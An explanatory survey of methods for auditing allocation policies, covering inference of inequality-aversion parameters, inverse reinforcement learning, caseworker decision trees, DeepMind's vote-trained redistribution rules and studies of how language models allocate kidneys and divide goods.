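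Estimates of p from comparisons varied more when the true value was −1.62 than when it was 1.62. The researchers suspect that changing p makes less difference to the fit when p is negative. This is awkward for auditors because strongly prioritarian formulas have a negative p, while values above 1 favour people who are already better off.

The mathematical guarantees also concern how well the fitted function predicts similar decisions, which doesn't require finding the right p. In simulations where only about 71% of the comparisons were correct on average, the fitted functions still predicted more than 93% of the true preferences when the weights were known. If an agency faced only one kind of case, very different values of p might predict its decisions perfectly.

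### What one list reveals about p

For example, a policy that maximises the power mean of welfare among the six applicants for three places selects B, C and D for every p from about 0.1 to 1, and A, B and C for every lower value. A single list of selected applicants therefore only narrows p to a range.

Watching the policy repeat the same choice would not help, but changing the number of places would.

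| Places | Who gets them as p falls from 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | D, then B below 0.71, then A below −0.65 |
| 2 | B and D, then B and C below 0.22, then A and B below 0 |
| 3 | B, C and D, then A, B and C below 0.09 |
| 4 | B, C, D and E, then A, B, C and D below 0.65 |
| 5 | Everyone except F, whatever the value of p |

If the policy gave places to B and D when there were two available, and to A, B, C and D when there were four, then p would have to be between 0.22 and 0.65. A full ranking of the six in the order B, D, C, A, E, F would give the same range.

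To narrow the range of p further, the auditor needs a new case that splits it. Suppose a place would raise G's welfare from 1 to 4 and H's from 4 to 9. The square root of welfare rises by 1 in both cases, so a policy with p below 0.5 serves G and one with p above 0.5 serves H. An auditor who can pose hypothetical cases, for example to a language model, can choose each one based on the previous answers, but an auditor with only past decisions depends on whether they happen to include the right cases.

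People can also answer such questions directly. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 UK adults how valuable it would be to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from various starting levels. With a rise from 2 to 3 set at 100, the median answer for a rise from 9 to 10 was 49. The estimated α is 0.48, which makes p about 0.52 and the welfare function close to a sum of square roots.

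That p would rank the six applicants B, D, C, A, E, F, but it should not be taken as a precise measure of public opinion. α was about −0.1 among respondents who said the questions made no sense to them and 0.61 among those who found them completely clear. Layard and Oparina also report that a smaller study, which asked people to choose between gambles, found much stronger aversion to inequality.

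Adding a constant to everyone's welfare can change whom a formula selects, so an auditor who set the zero of the welfare scale at a different point from the designer could also recover the wrong p from otherwise accurate data.

The method also produces a value of p for a decision-maker who doesn't use a power mean. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) studies welfare functions in which concern for the worst off depends on how well off people are overall. In one of its examples, the best policy switches to treating the strongest patients once ventilators become scarce enough. If an auditor pooled a hospital's decisions from ordinary months and a crisis, the estimated p might describe neither period.

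### Values, beliefs and mistakes

All of this assumes that the decision-maker knew what a place would do for each applicant and chose accordingly. Without that assumption, a list of B, C and D has many other explanations. The policy may sum logarithms, which should have put A ahead of D, but estimate A's gain as 1.5 when it is really 2. An official may have meant to serve the worst off first and mixed up A's file with D's.

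This is a general problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer an agent's aim from its behaviour. The aim is represented by a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) point out that even if an agent behaves perfectly, many reward functions would make its behaviour optimal. For instance, any behaviour would be optimal if every action earned a reward of zero. They suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour most outperforms the alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but the agent may have had a different aim.

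In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the agent behaves perfectly. They explain behaviour by combining a reward function with a *planner*, which turns the agent's aims into actions and includes its biases and errors. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof is trivial, because for any reward function we can define a planner that produces the observed behaviour.

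Choosing the simplest explanation of past decisions does not reliably identify the values behind them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation, and show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any could be. For example, the agent might value nothing and just happen to act this way, or it might value doing exactly what it did. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. Neither past decisions nor simplicity can therefore distinguish a policy that successfully maximises welfare from one that aims to minimise it and always does the opposite of what it intends. They argue that a realistic account of human values and biases would be more complicated than the absurd ones, though this argument is mostly qualitative.

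More cases would not solve this problem. Adding cases narrowed the range of p because we assumed that the policy chose well by its own standards, but a policy that always chose badly by the opposite standards would make the same decision in every new case. We know enough about people and agencies to rule out that a housing agency is trying to make people homeless and failing, but we could not have learned this from the agency's decisions alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call such background beliefs *normative assumptions*, and they think a few of them may be enough to infer the rest from data.

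### Narrowing the explanations

The most common assumption is that people choose competently, apart from random errors. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that economists and computer scientists independently developed similar mathematics for inferring preferences from choices, and that both groups assume people are trying to maximise something. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used this assumption to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

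Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that inferring an agent's true preferences is necessary for understanding the agent but not for imitating its behaviour. A route planner can therefore succeed without a correct account of why people drive as they do, but an auditor needs such an account because the aim is to understand the agent. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which a wrong model of how people choose led to large errors in the inferred values, although the errors shrank as the model improved.

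When software makes the decisions, an auditor can partly test competence by checking whether the program selected the applicants with the highest scores. This can rule out mixed-up files, but the scores may still rest on wrong estimates of benefit.

It helps to measure beliefs about benefits separately, because different combinations of beliefs and welfare weights can produce the same decisions. Suppose a caseworker gives a place to someone from a particular group only if that person would gain at least 25% more than the other candidate. The caseworker may estimate the gains correctly and give the group a welfare weight of 0.8. But a caseworker who weights everyone equally and underestimates the group's gains by a fifth would make the same decisions, and so would one who gives the group a weight of 1.6 but believes its members gain only half as much as they do.

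*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2025) draws curves that join all the combinations of preferences and beliefs that produce the same amount of discrimination. It finds that fewer than 7% of empirical papers considered inaccurate beliefs, and shows that researchers who ignore such beliefs will mistake them for prejudice. The paper examines three remedies: asking decision-makers what they believe, varying how much information they have, and giving them accurate information. The last can also help show whether someone lacked the facts or had a motive for getting them wrong. With a learned policy that predicts benefit, an auditor can similarly replace the predictions with better estimates and check whether the policy still selects the same people.

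If several explanations remain, the auditor can report all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep the whole set of reward functions that fit the evidence and choose the answer that does best under the least favourable of them. A range of values can still settle some practical questions. If p is between 0.22 and 0.65, the auditor can't say whether the policy would serve G before H, but can say that it would serve a new applicant who could rise from 1 to 3 before E, who would rise from 8 to 11, because that order changes only at about 0.75. Such a report still assumes that the policy is competent. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without some such assumption the set would include every possible value.

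### Describing decisions with short rules

An auditor can also describe a pattern of decisions without inferring anyone's values. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, did this for homelessness caseworkers in St. Louis, Missouri. Caseworkers are a standard example of *street-level bureaucrats*, officials who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion in applying policy. The theory is that they settle most cases with simple rules and save their time for the difficult ones.

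The study used records of 12,715 households that first entered the homelessness system between 2007 and 2014, when St. Louis had no explicit formula for deciding which households got which service. The records included 34 facts about each household, such as age, income and calls to a hotline. Caseworkers gave 4,977 households help to avoid losing their homes, 4,441 a place in an emergency shelter, 2,451 transitional housing, and 846 rapid rehousing. The researchers concentrated on emergency shelter and transitional housing. Transitional housing is the more intensive of the two and generally does more to prevent a return to homelessness.

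They looked for simple rules by fitting decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions) with at most four levels. They scored how well each tree predicted who received a service by the probability that it would rank a random recipient household above a random non-recipient household. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The short trees scored 0.76 for shelter and 0.87 for transitional housing. A much more complex model that combines many trees scored 0.95 and 0.94.

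Pokharel and colleagues conclude that caseworkers were consistent even where they did not follow simple rules, which eases worries about arbitrary treatment. The scores may slightly overstate this consistency, because one of the 34 facts, the time between a household's first call and its placement, may partly result from the caseworker's choice. Consistent decisions can also be unfair. According to the short tree, transitional housing typically went to households headed by a man with a monthly income of at most $666.50 who had called the hotline before or was under 23. If a woman headed the household, she typically had to be under 19 to get it. The researchers suggest that men may have had more health problems or addictions, but the tree cannot show whether caseworkers were responding to those or simply favouring men.

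The researchers treat a decision as discretionary if the short trees failed to predict it. This applied to 3,065 of 12,546 households, or about a quarter. In 688 cases the trees predicted a shelter but the caseworker chose transitional housing, and in 749 cases it was the other way round. For each household, the researchers calculated a vulnerability score and estimated the benefit of the more intensive service:

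benefit = probability of returning to homelessness after shelter − probability of returning after transitional housing

They compared each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size for which the trees had made the same prediction. Both discretionary groups were less vulnerable than the random ones, so caseworkers seem to have followed the usual rules for the most vulnerable households. Households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing had significantly more to gain from it than the random groups. Caseworkers had no estimates of these gains at the time, so the researchers credit the caseworkers' experience and judgement.

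The households that caseworkers moved down to a shelter would have gained about as much from transitional housing as the random groups. The researchers also count this in the caseworkers' favour, because they did not single out the households with the most to lose. But caseworkers choosing purely by benefit would have moved down the households that stood to gain least from transitional housing, and there is no clear sign that they did.

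"Discretion" here also includes everything a four-level tree cannot represent. A caseworker may have followed a more complicated rule, or the transitional housing may have been full that day. The estimates of benefit have the same weakness as those for homeless young people, since caseworkers may have chosen services for reasons the records leave out. This could make the caseworkers look better than they were at spotting who would benefit.

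## Comparing a learned rule with named theories of justice

If an auditor can run a policy instead of relying on its past decisions, and the number of possible inputs is manageable, they can compute its decision for every input.

An auditor can compare a learned policy directly with theories of justice by writing each theory as a formula that uses the same inputs as the policy. The auditor then combines the formulas into one family with adjustable parameters, which also includes compromises between the theories. Plotting the learned rule beside this family shows where they agree and whether, for some inputs, no member of the family gives the same answer as the rule.

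In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a neural network to divide money between players of a game, using only the players' votes as its goal. They then examined which theory of justice the resulting rule resembled.

### The investment game

Four players each receive coins at the start of every round. One player gets 10, and the other three all get the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 depending on the group. These *endowments* are random and stay the same throughout. Each player privately decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a referee divides it among the four.

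The referee uses a different formula under each of the three theories that Koster and colleagues chose. In these formulas, c is a player's contribution, and ρ is that contribution as a fraction of the player's endowment. C is the sum of all four contributions, and P is the sum of all four fractions.

strict egalitarian payout = 1.6 × C / 4

libertarian payout = 1.6 × c

liberal egalitarian payout = 1.6 × C × ρ / P

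A strict egalitarian rule ignores what players contributed. A libertarian rule returns to each player what their own coins earned. A liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the share of their coins they contributed, so their payout depends on their choices but not on their starting position. In an invented example round, Rosa is the richest player and the fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6.

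| Player | Endowment | Contribution | Fraction given | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| Sam | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| Tom | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Una | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

In some rounds, two of the theories give the same payouts, so the results cannot tell them apart. If everyone contributes everything, the strict and liberal egalitarian formulas both pay equal shares. If everyone has the same endowment, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian formulas give the same payouts whatever the players contribute.

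The formulas also leave out parts of the theories. In Nozick's libertarianism, whether people's holdings are just depends on how they acquired them, but this libertarian formula takes a random endowment as given. Utilitarianism and Rawls's difference principle have no formula here because neither specifies how a payout should depend on a contribution. A utilitarian who measured welfare in coins would pick whichever rule got people to contribute most, since every contributed coin adds 0.6 to the total. A follower of the difference principle would pick whichever rule left the worst-off player with the most. To test a learned rule against either theory, an auditor has to know how people respond to the rule.

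People respond differently to the three formulas. In a first experiment with 756 players, contributions fell over ten rounds of equal division, because a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute. Under the libertarian formula, contributions rose. Under the liberal egalitarian formula, the poorer players soon learned to contribute, but the richest player's contributions stayed flat when the others had only 2 or 4 coins. This is partly because, with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, full contributions would give everyone 8.8 coins, which is less than the 10 the richest player could have kept.

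### One family with two parameters

Koster and colleagues joined the three formulas with two mixing parameters, v and w:

payout = v × relative part + (1 − v) × absolute part

absolute part = 1.6 × (w × own contribution + (1 − w) × average contribution of the other three)

relative part = 1.6 × (C / P) × (w × own fraction + (1 − w) × average fraction of the other three)

The parameter v determines whether the rule counts coins or fractions of endowments, and w determines how much a player's payout depends on their own conduct. Setting w to 1 and v to 0 gives the libertarian formula, and setting both to 1 gives the liberal egalitarian one. When w is 1/4, each player's payout depends equally on everyone's contributions, so the payouts are equal for any v. Koster and colleagues call the whole family the "ideological manifold".

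The family can represent many compromises. With w at 1 and v at one half, Rosa would get about 10.1 coins, midway between her libertarian and liberal egalitarian payouts. But the family has limits that an auditor can work out in advance. When v and w are between 0 and 1, Una always gets at least 1.6 coins, so a learned rule that paid her nothing would lie outside the family.

### Training a rule to win votes

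Reinforcement learning needs far more games than people could play, so Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate human players, using pilot data from about 4,000 participants. They then held simulated elections between rules in the family. The liberal egalitarian rule beat all the others, though it won only 50.6% of the votes against the rule halfway between it and the libertarian one. They therefore trained the new rule to beat the liberal egalitarian one.

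The network that produced the new rule took as input each player's endowment, contribution and fraction given in the current round, and returned four shares that added up to 1. Over 10,000 updates, the researchers adjusted it to win as many votes as possible from the simulated players. Because it had no memory of earlier rounds, an auditor can compute its output for every input. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, there are only 1,375 possible rounds.

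The simulated players voted according to a formula. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their *relative payout*, meaning what they received from the fund divided by their endowment. The researchers therefore set

probability of voting for rule A = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (relative payout under A − relative payout under B)))

The sum of these probabilities is the training objective, which works much like a social welfare function. When two players are equally undecided, an extra coin for someone with an endowment of 2 raises the objective five times as much as an extra coin for someone with 10. Training therefore favoured poorer players before the network had learned anything. This preference came from how people had voted, but because of it, a rule that pays people relative to their means was not a complete surprise.

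### How people voted

In the main experiment, 2,508 new participants played ten rounds under each of two referees, then voted for the one they wanted to play with again. The referees were labelled only A and B, so participants had to learn from experience how each divided the fund. The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), gives the same totals and also breaks the votes down by endowment. For the liberal egalitarian contest, the breakdown contains 24 more votes than the total in the text, and would make the learned rule's share 53.8%. The last column of the table covers a fourth rival, which the researchers trained with simulated rational players.

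| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against the rule trained with rational players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% | 51% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% | 64% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% | 48% |

The liberal egalitarian rule did best where inequality was greatest. Koster and colleagues combine the two most unequal conditions, where the learned rule won 47.4% of the votes, and find no reliable difference. Combining them obscures the learned rule's worst result, which was 44% in the most unequal condition. If the votes were independent, chance would produce a gap that large just over 1% of the time. But four players share each game, so the votes are not independent, and the evidence of a real difference is weaker than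 that percentage suggests.

The simulated players had not predicted this. They gave the learned rule between 51% and 52% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality, whereas its support among real players ranged from 44% to 65%. Some of that range is noise. The libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical when endowments are equal, so the 60% and 65% in the bottom row are two measurements of the same vote share.

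The researchers also compared the learned rule with human referees. They recruited 61 former players, trained them for up to an hour with simulated players, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. New groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 then played under a human referee and under the learned rule, and gave the learned rule 62.4% of their votes (63.3% in the preprint). The human referees were less willing to give the richest player a low payout, and gave too little to poorer players who had contributed generously. They had much less practice than the network, but unlike the network they could take earlier rounds into account.

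### Where the learned rule leaves the family

To see what the network had learned, Koster and colleagues plotted the richest player's share of the fund against the fraction of the endowment that player gave and the average fraction the other three gave. They drew the same plot for each named theory. The learned rule looked broadly liberal egalitarian, because it paid people according to how much they gave relative to their means. But it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their endowment.

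A simple invented rule with a similar shape gives each player a share in proportion to how far their fraction exceeds one half, and nothing if it doesn't. In the example, Rosa would get 7.3 coins, Sam 12.2, Tom 6.1 and Una none. Rosa happens to get the same amount as under the liberal egalitarian formula, and the main change is that Una's money goes to Sam. No rule in the family pays Una less than 1.6 coins, so none of them fits in this region.

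The description "almost nothing below half" cannot be true of every round. The network always pays out the whole fund, and its design guarantees equal shares to players with identical endowments and contributions. If four players each have 10 coins and contribute one, each gets a quarter of the fund. Low contributors lose their share only when someone else has given more. The plots average over the three poorer players, so they cannot show how the rule treats one free rider when the other two are generous. An auditor with access to the network should check such cases separately.

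Koster and colleagues conclude that the rule is "not readily assigned to a specific philosophy of distributive justice" and combines ideas from across the political spectrum. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) similarly call it a hybrid of progressive redistribution and stern treatment of free riders in their review of the field, *Deep mechanism design*. The rule does not match any one of the formulas, but it may still fit one of the philosophies. A cut-off on the fraction given is compatible with liberal egalitarianism because it penalises a choice rather than a starting position. If the family of formulas had a third parameter for the cut-off, with zero giving the ordinary liberal egalitarian formula, the learned rule might fit within it. Whether a rule fits "no single theory" therefore depends partly on how broadly the auditor defines the theories.

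The learned rule may also give low contributors so little because they deserve little, or because withholding money makes people contribute more, which leaves more to share out and wins votes. The second explanation is closer to how the training worked, and the review offers a similar one for groups with equal endowments. In those groups, the rule paid generous contributors more than the libertarian formula would, presumably so that players would discover sooner that contributing pays. The network's last-round payouts would not show which explanation is right. Someone who cared only about incentives would have no reason to withhold money in that round, when it can no longer change anyone's behaviour, but the network received no round number and so could not use one to treat the last round differently.

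### The version trained with rational players

Economists often assume that people maximise their own earnings. Koster and colleagues therefore trained a second rule with simulated players who adjusted their contributions after each round to earn more. The training was otherwise the same as before, including the formula by which players voted.

When endowments were unequal, the second rule paid the richest player little and gave most of the money to the other three. With real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing and the fund shrank, so even the players the rule was meant to favour suffered. Although the rule seems an obvious way to win three votes out of four, 57.2% of the 736 participants preferred the original rule.

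When endowments were equal, the two rules performed almost identically, and the original won 48% of the votes. An auditor who tested them only on equal groups could have concluded that they followed the same principles. Both had been trained to win votes, but they treated the rich differently because they were based on different assumptions about how people behave.

### Training without a chosen rival

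In Democratic AI, the researchers chose the liberal egalitarian rule as the rival and wrote the voting formula themselves. Either choice could have pushed the network towards liberal egalitarianism. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) avoided both choices in *HCMD-zero*. They had groups of people play two games under the same untrained rule and vote for the game they preferred, so only the players' behaviour differed between the games. The researchers trained simulated players on these choices, used the simulated players to improve the rule through elections against copies of itself, and repeated the process with new people. A model learned from the data how endowments, contributions and payouts affected votes, and the researchers did not divide payouts by endowments beforehand.

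After seven cycles and 1,656 participants, the new rule resembled the earlier one, including in its harsh treatment of low contributors. It won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This makes it less likely that the first result was an artefact of the rival or the voting formula, though the game and the kind of participants were the same.

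The final learned rule was not uniformly harsh, and in one case it was more lenient than the liberal egalitarian formula. The three poorer players had 8 coins each and contributed 2, while the richest contributed nothing. The learned rule still gave the richest player about 6% of the fund, whereas the formula would have given that player nothing.

### Rules that shift with circumstances

A fixed pair of parameters cannot describe a rule whose principles change with conditions. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a game in which four players depend on a shared pool of up to 200 units. Each round, a planner hands out units from the pool. Players keep some and return the rest, and the returned amount grows by 40%. The game ends if the pool runs out. The researchers trained the planner to maximise the total that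 players kept over the whole game, rather than to win votes.

They again began with a family of simple rules, this time with one parameter, m:

offer = m × (pool / 4) + (1 − m) × pool × (player's last return / everyone's last returns)

Equal offers (m = 1) encouraged free riding, and the pool usually collapsed. Proportional offers (m = 0) kept 60% of games going for all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returned nothing got nothing in the next round, so they could never return anything again. The learned planner produced a total about 150% higher than the best of these rules did. With the planner, the Gini coefficient was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under proportional offers.

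No single value of m describes the learned planner, because it offered more equal amounts when the pool was fuller. It also cut off people who returned too little, typically for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to draw them back. The planner had a memory, so its offers depended on earlier rounds as well as the current one, and a simple plot could not cover every case. The researchers instead gave it false pool sizes and watched how its offers changed. An auditor could use the same test on other policies with memory.

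They then looked for a formula that would do much the same, and settled on

m = (pool / 200)^22

With this exponent, m is about 0.1 when the pool is 90% full, 0.32 at 95% and 0.8 at 99%. The formula is therefore almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full, when it quickly becomes egalitarian. In a new experiment, it produced about as large a total as the learned planner but with less inequality, so it was a good substitute for the planner but not an exact description of it.

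Players said the formula was fairer and easier to understand, and that they would rather play with it again. They preferred it even to a retrained planner that produced a larger total. Part of this preference may be due to the instructions, which explained how the formula worked but described the planner only as aiming to make everyone as much money as possible.

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated larger populations in which each person shares several pools with neighbours. Equal division drove cooperation almost to zero, while proportional division sustained it at about 0.5 with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 1 and lowered the Gini coefficient to about 0.3. The researchers summarised its policy as a mixture of equal and proportional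 division that depends on how many connections a person has. It protects poorly connected people from poverty, rewards moderately connected people for contributing, and reduces the advantage of the best connected. None of the three named theories treats a person's number of connections as morally important in itself, and the planner may have used it only because doing so helped to keep people cooperating. No humans took part, so the results depend on the simulated behaviour.

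### Majority approval as a standard

Majority approval is a contestable standard, although Koster and colleagues present voting as a way to avoid imposing researchers' values on a system. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) argue that Democratic AI is essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. They argue that, beyond finding the most popular policy, democracy needs political leadership, organisations that represent different groups, and deliberation, in which people may change their minds after hearing each other's reasons. The players in the game could not discuss anything. Tacchetti and colleagues accept that votes provide only a limited version of democracy.

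Players also voted mostly out of self-interest, according to the preprint. When the researchers asked them about the two referees, their answers about which one would make them better off best predicted their votes, though their answers about fairness predicted votes too. A high vote share therefore shows that people liked living under a rule in the position they had, which is not quite a moral judgement. They might judge the same rule differently if they did not know which position they would have.

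Disagreement between voters may also help explain why the learned rule looks like a hybrid. *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2005) used an experiment to estimate how many people follow each of the same three theories. If voters hold different theories, a rule that maximises their combined votes may be a compromise that none of them would defend on principle.

The best-known objection is that a majority can mistreat a minority. Koster and colleagues raise it themselves and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. They consider the problem less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as in most societies. In a summary for DeepMind's website, they add that they had made the better-endowed players the minority. The training also maximised the total number of votes rather than the chance of a majority, which created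 some incentive for policies that appealed to every player.

Every unequal group in the experiments had one rich player and three poorer ones. The rich player could be outvoted three to one but had the most coins to contribute, which is why the rule that neglected this player failed. The experiments did not test the harder case of three rich players and one poor one, in which the poor player could be outvoted and would also have few coins to contribute. The outcome is hard to predict, because under the researchers' voting formula a small payment might still be enough to win the poor player's vote.

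## Putting test cases to language models that allocate

To find out whom a large language model would favour, auditors describe cases to it and record its choices. They can't check every possible input, because the model accepts any text. By contrast, the rule that Koster and colleagues trained to win votes took only a few numbers as input, so an auditor could compute its payouts for every possible round. Auditors also can't learn how a language model would distribute things by reading its training objective, because developers train it to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. In the process, it picks up whatever ideas about fairness the text contains.

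Researchers have mostly used three designs. In a pairwise choice, the model picks which of two people gets a good, and the auditor varies the people's traits to see which ones change the choice. In a division task, the model divides several goods or judges a proposed division, and the auditor compares its answers with formal definitions of fairness. In repeated allocation, the model hands out a good over many rounds and receives the results, so the auditor can measure how unequal the shares become.

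The results conflict. Depending on the study, language models look utilitarian, egalitarian or inclined to draw lots.

### Choosing between two patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models pairs of patients who needed the same kidney, and compared the models' choices with those of people in earlier experiments. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3.

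The first experiment used 14 pairs of patients, described by age, drinks per day before diagnosis and number of dependents. In nine pairs, the patients differed in only one of these. Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, but their choices differed on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models favoured patients with more when nothing else differed, but their choices departed from those of the human majority when age or drinking differed too.

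A second experiment tested how the models weigh one trait against another. It combined two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits and two states of health into eight profiles, and asked about all 28 pairs. The 289 human participants usually put age before drinking, but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had also had cancer. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

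Dickerson and colleagues compare this to a lexicographic order, in which one trait settles every case where it differs. Eight profiles cannot establish that the order is lexicographic, because a rule that gave age more points than drinking and health combined would make the same choices. An auditor could tell the two apart by comparing patients closer in age, since a lexicographic rule would still favour a patient of 49 over one of 50, however much the younger one drank.

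A third experiment included pairs of patients with an obvious choice and pairs that had divided people in earlier research. The models agreed with people on the obvious pairs, but on the controversial ones they often chose the patient whom fewer people had favoured. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient would work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity. The models therefore leaned further towards maximising benefit than people did.

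Dickerson and colleagues then repeated the first experiment with a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it at similar rates across the pairs, but the models hardly ever chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than any other model, though still far less often than people. The models also rarely chose the third option when the researchers replaced the coin with a statement that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the patients were too similar, or that the model needed more information.

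The study treats a coin flip as indecision, but it can also be a considered choice. On Broome's account of fairness, two patients with equal claims should have equal chances, and someone who held that view would flip the coin without hesitating. The experiment cannot distinguish that choice from indecision.

Even without a coin, people's answers varied more than the models' did. About 17% of human answers went against the majority choice for the pair, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since the researchers compared many people with repeated runs of one program. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital using a single model would keep getting that model's answer, however divided the public was.

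They also *fine-tuned* four smaller open models, training them further on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, and tested them on later decisions by the same people. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58.0% to 76.7%, though a simple decision tree reached 77.6%. With the coin option included, Qwen's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 65.8%. The fine-tuned models flipped coins more often, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over three quarters of the flips that people made.

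### Responsibility for illness

In August 2026, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, by three of the same researchers (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), found that models chose at random most of the time. The study described two patients who need a kidney. Patient B has a history of smoking, heavy drinking, drug use or poor diet, and Patient A does not.

The researchers tested 12 models. Five came out in April 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4), two in March (GPT-5.4 mini and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and one in February (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The other four were Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025), Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) and Llama 3.3 (December 2024). They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 configurations.

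The table gives average ratings from people and from all configurations. Higher numbers mean stronger agreement. The last two rows come from a separate set of cases.

| Statement about Patient B | Scale | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the behaviour | 1–5 | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Responsible for the organ failure | 1–5 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Responsible for not getting the transplant | 1–5 | 3.56 | 3.37 |
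| Deciding by B's behaviour would be unfair | 1–7 | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| B's own fault for not getting the kidney | 1–7 | 4.84 | 2.90 |

In the separate cases, Patient B has given up the habit, and a doctor expects B to recover as well and live as long as A. The kidney can go to A, to B or to one of them at random. About 68% of people chose A and 3% chose B. The models chose the random option in 82.6% of trials. Configurations with reasoning chose A 9.4% of the time, and those without it 24.7%. But Llama 4 Scout chose A almost every time and never chose the random option. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern but gave the kidney to B in about a fifth of its trials.

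Hosseini and colleagues call this a gap between judgment and consequence. They suggest that people reason from what each person deserves, so responsibility affects who should bear a burden, whereas the models' answers reflect a commitment to equal treatment. The gap is real but smaller than the headline finding implies, because the models agreed with people only about some kinds of blame. The models rated B as responsible for smoking but mostly disagreed that not getting the kidney was B's own fault.

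The agreement also depended on what B knew. People's ratings hardly changed with B's access to information about the risks. The models rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 5.07 out of 7 when B had known of the danger, close to the human average of 5.17, but at only 2.08 when B could not easily have found out. Their ratings were similarly low when another person or an AI agent had told B that the habit was safe. This pattern resembles the liberal egalitarian view that people should answer for their choices but not their circumstances. B's knowledge also had some effect on who received the kidney. A received it in 24.2% of trials when B knew the risks and in 7.5% when B could not easily have known.

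According to the paper, reasoning widens the gap. Turning reasoning on raised the ratings of B's responsibility for the disease and for missing the transplant. The share of random choices also rose, from 81.5% to 88.0%, but mainly because of two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's choices of A fell from 32.8% of trials to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five models chose A in at most 5% of trials with or without reasoning, so reasoning could not have lowered that share much.

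### Dividing goods

Researchers who study how to divide several goods use two main standards. A division is *proportional* if each of n people receives at least 1/n of the total value, by their own valuation. It is *envy-free* if nobody values another person's share more than their own.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, September 2026) tells the respondent to imagine being one of four pirates with a treasure of ten items. In one case the respondent values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73. This share is proportional for the respondent because it is worth more than a quarter of the total, which is $59. But if another pirate gets the diamond, the stone bust and the treasure map, which the respondent values at $89 together, the respondent would prefer that share, so the division is not envy-free.

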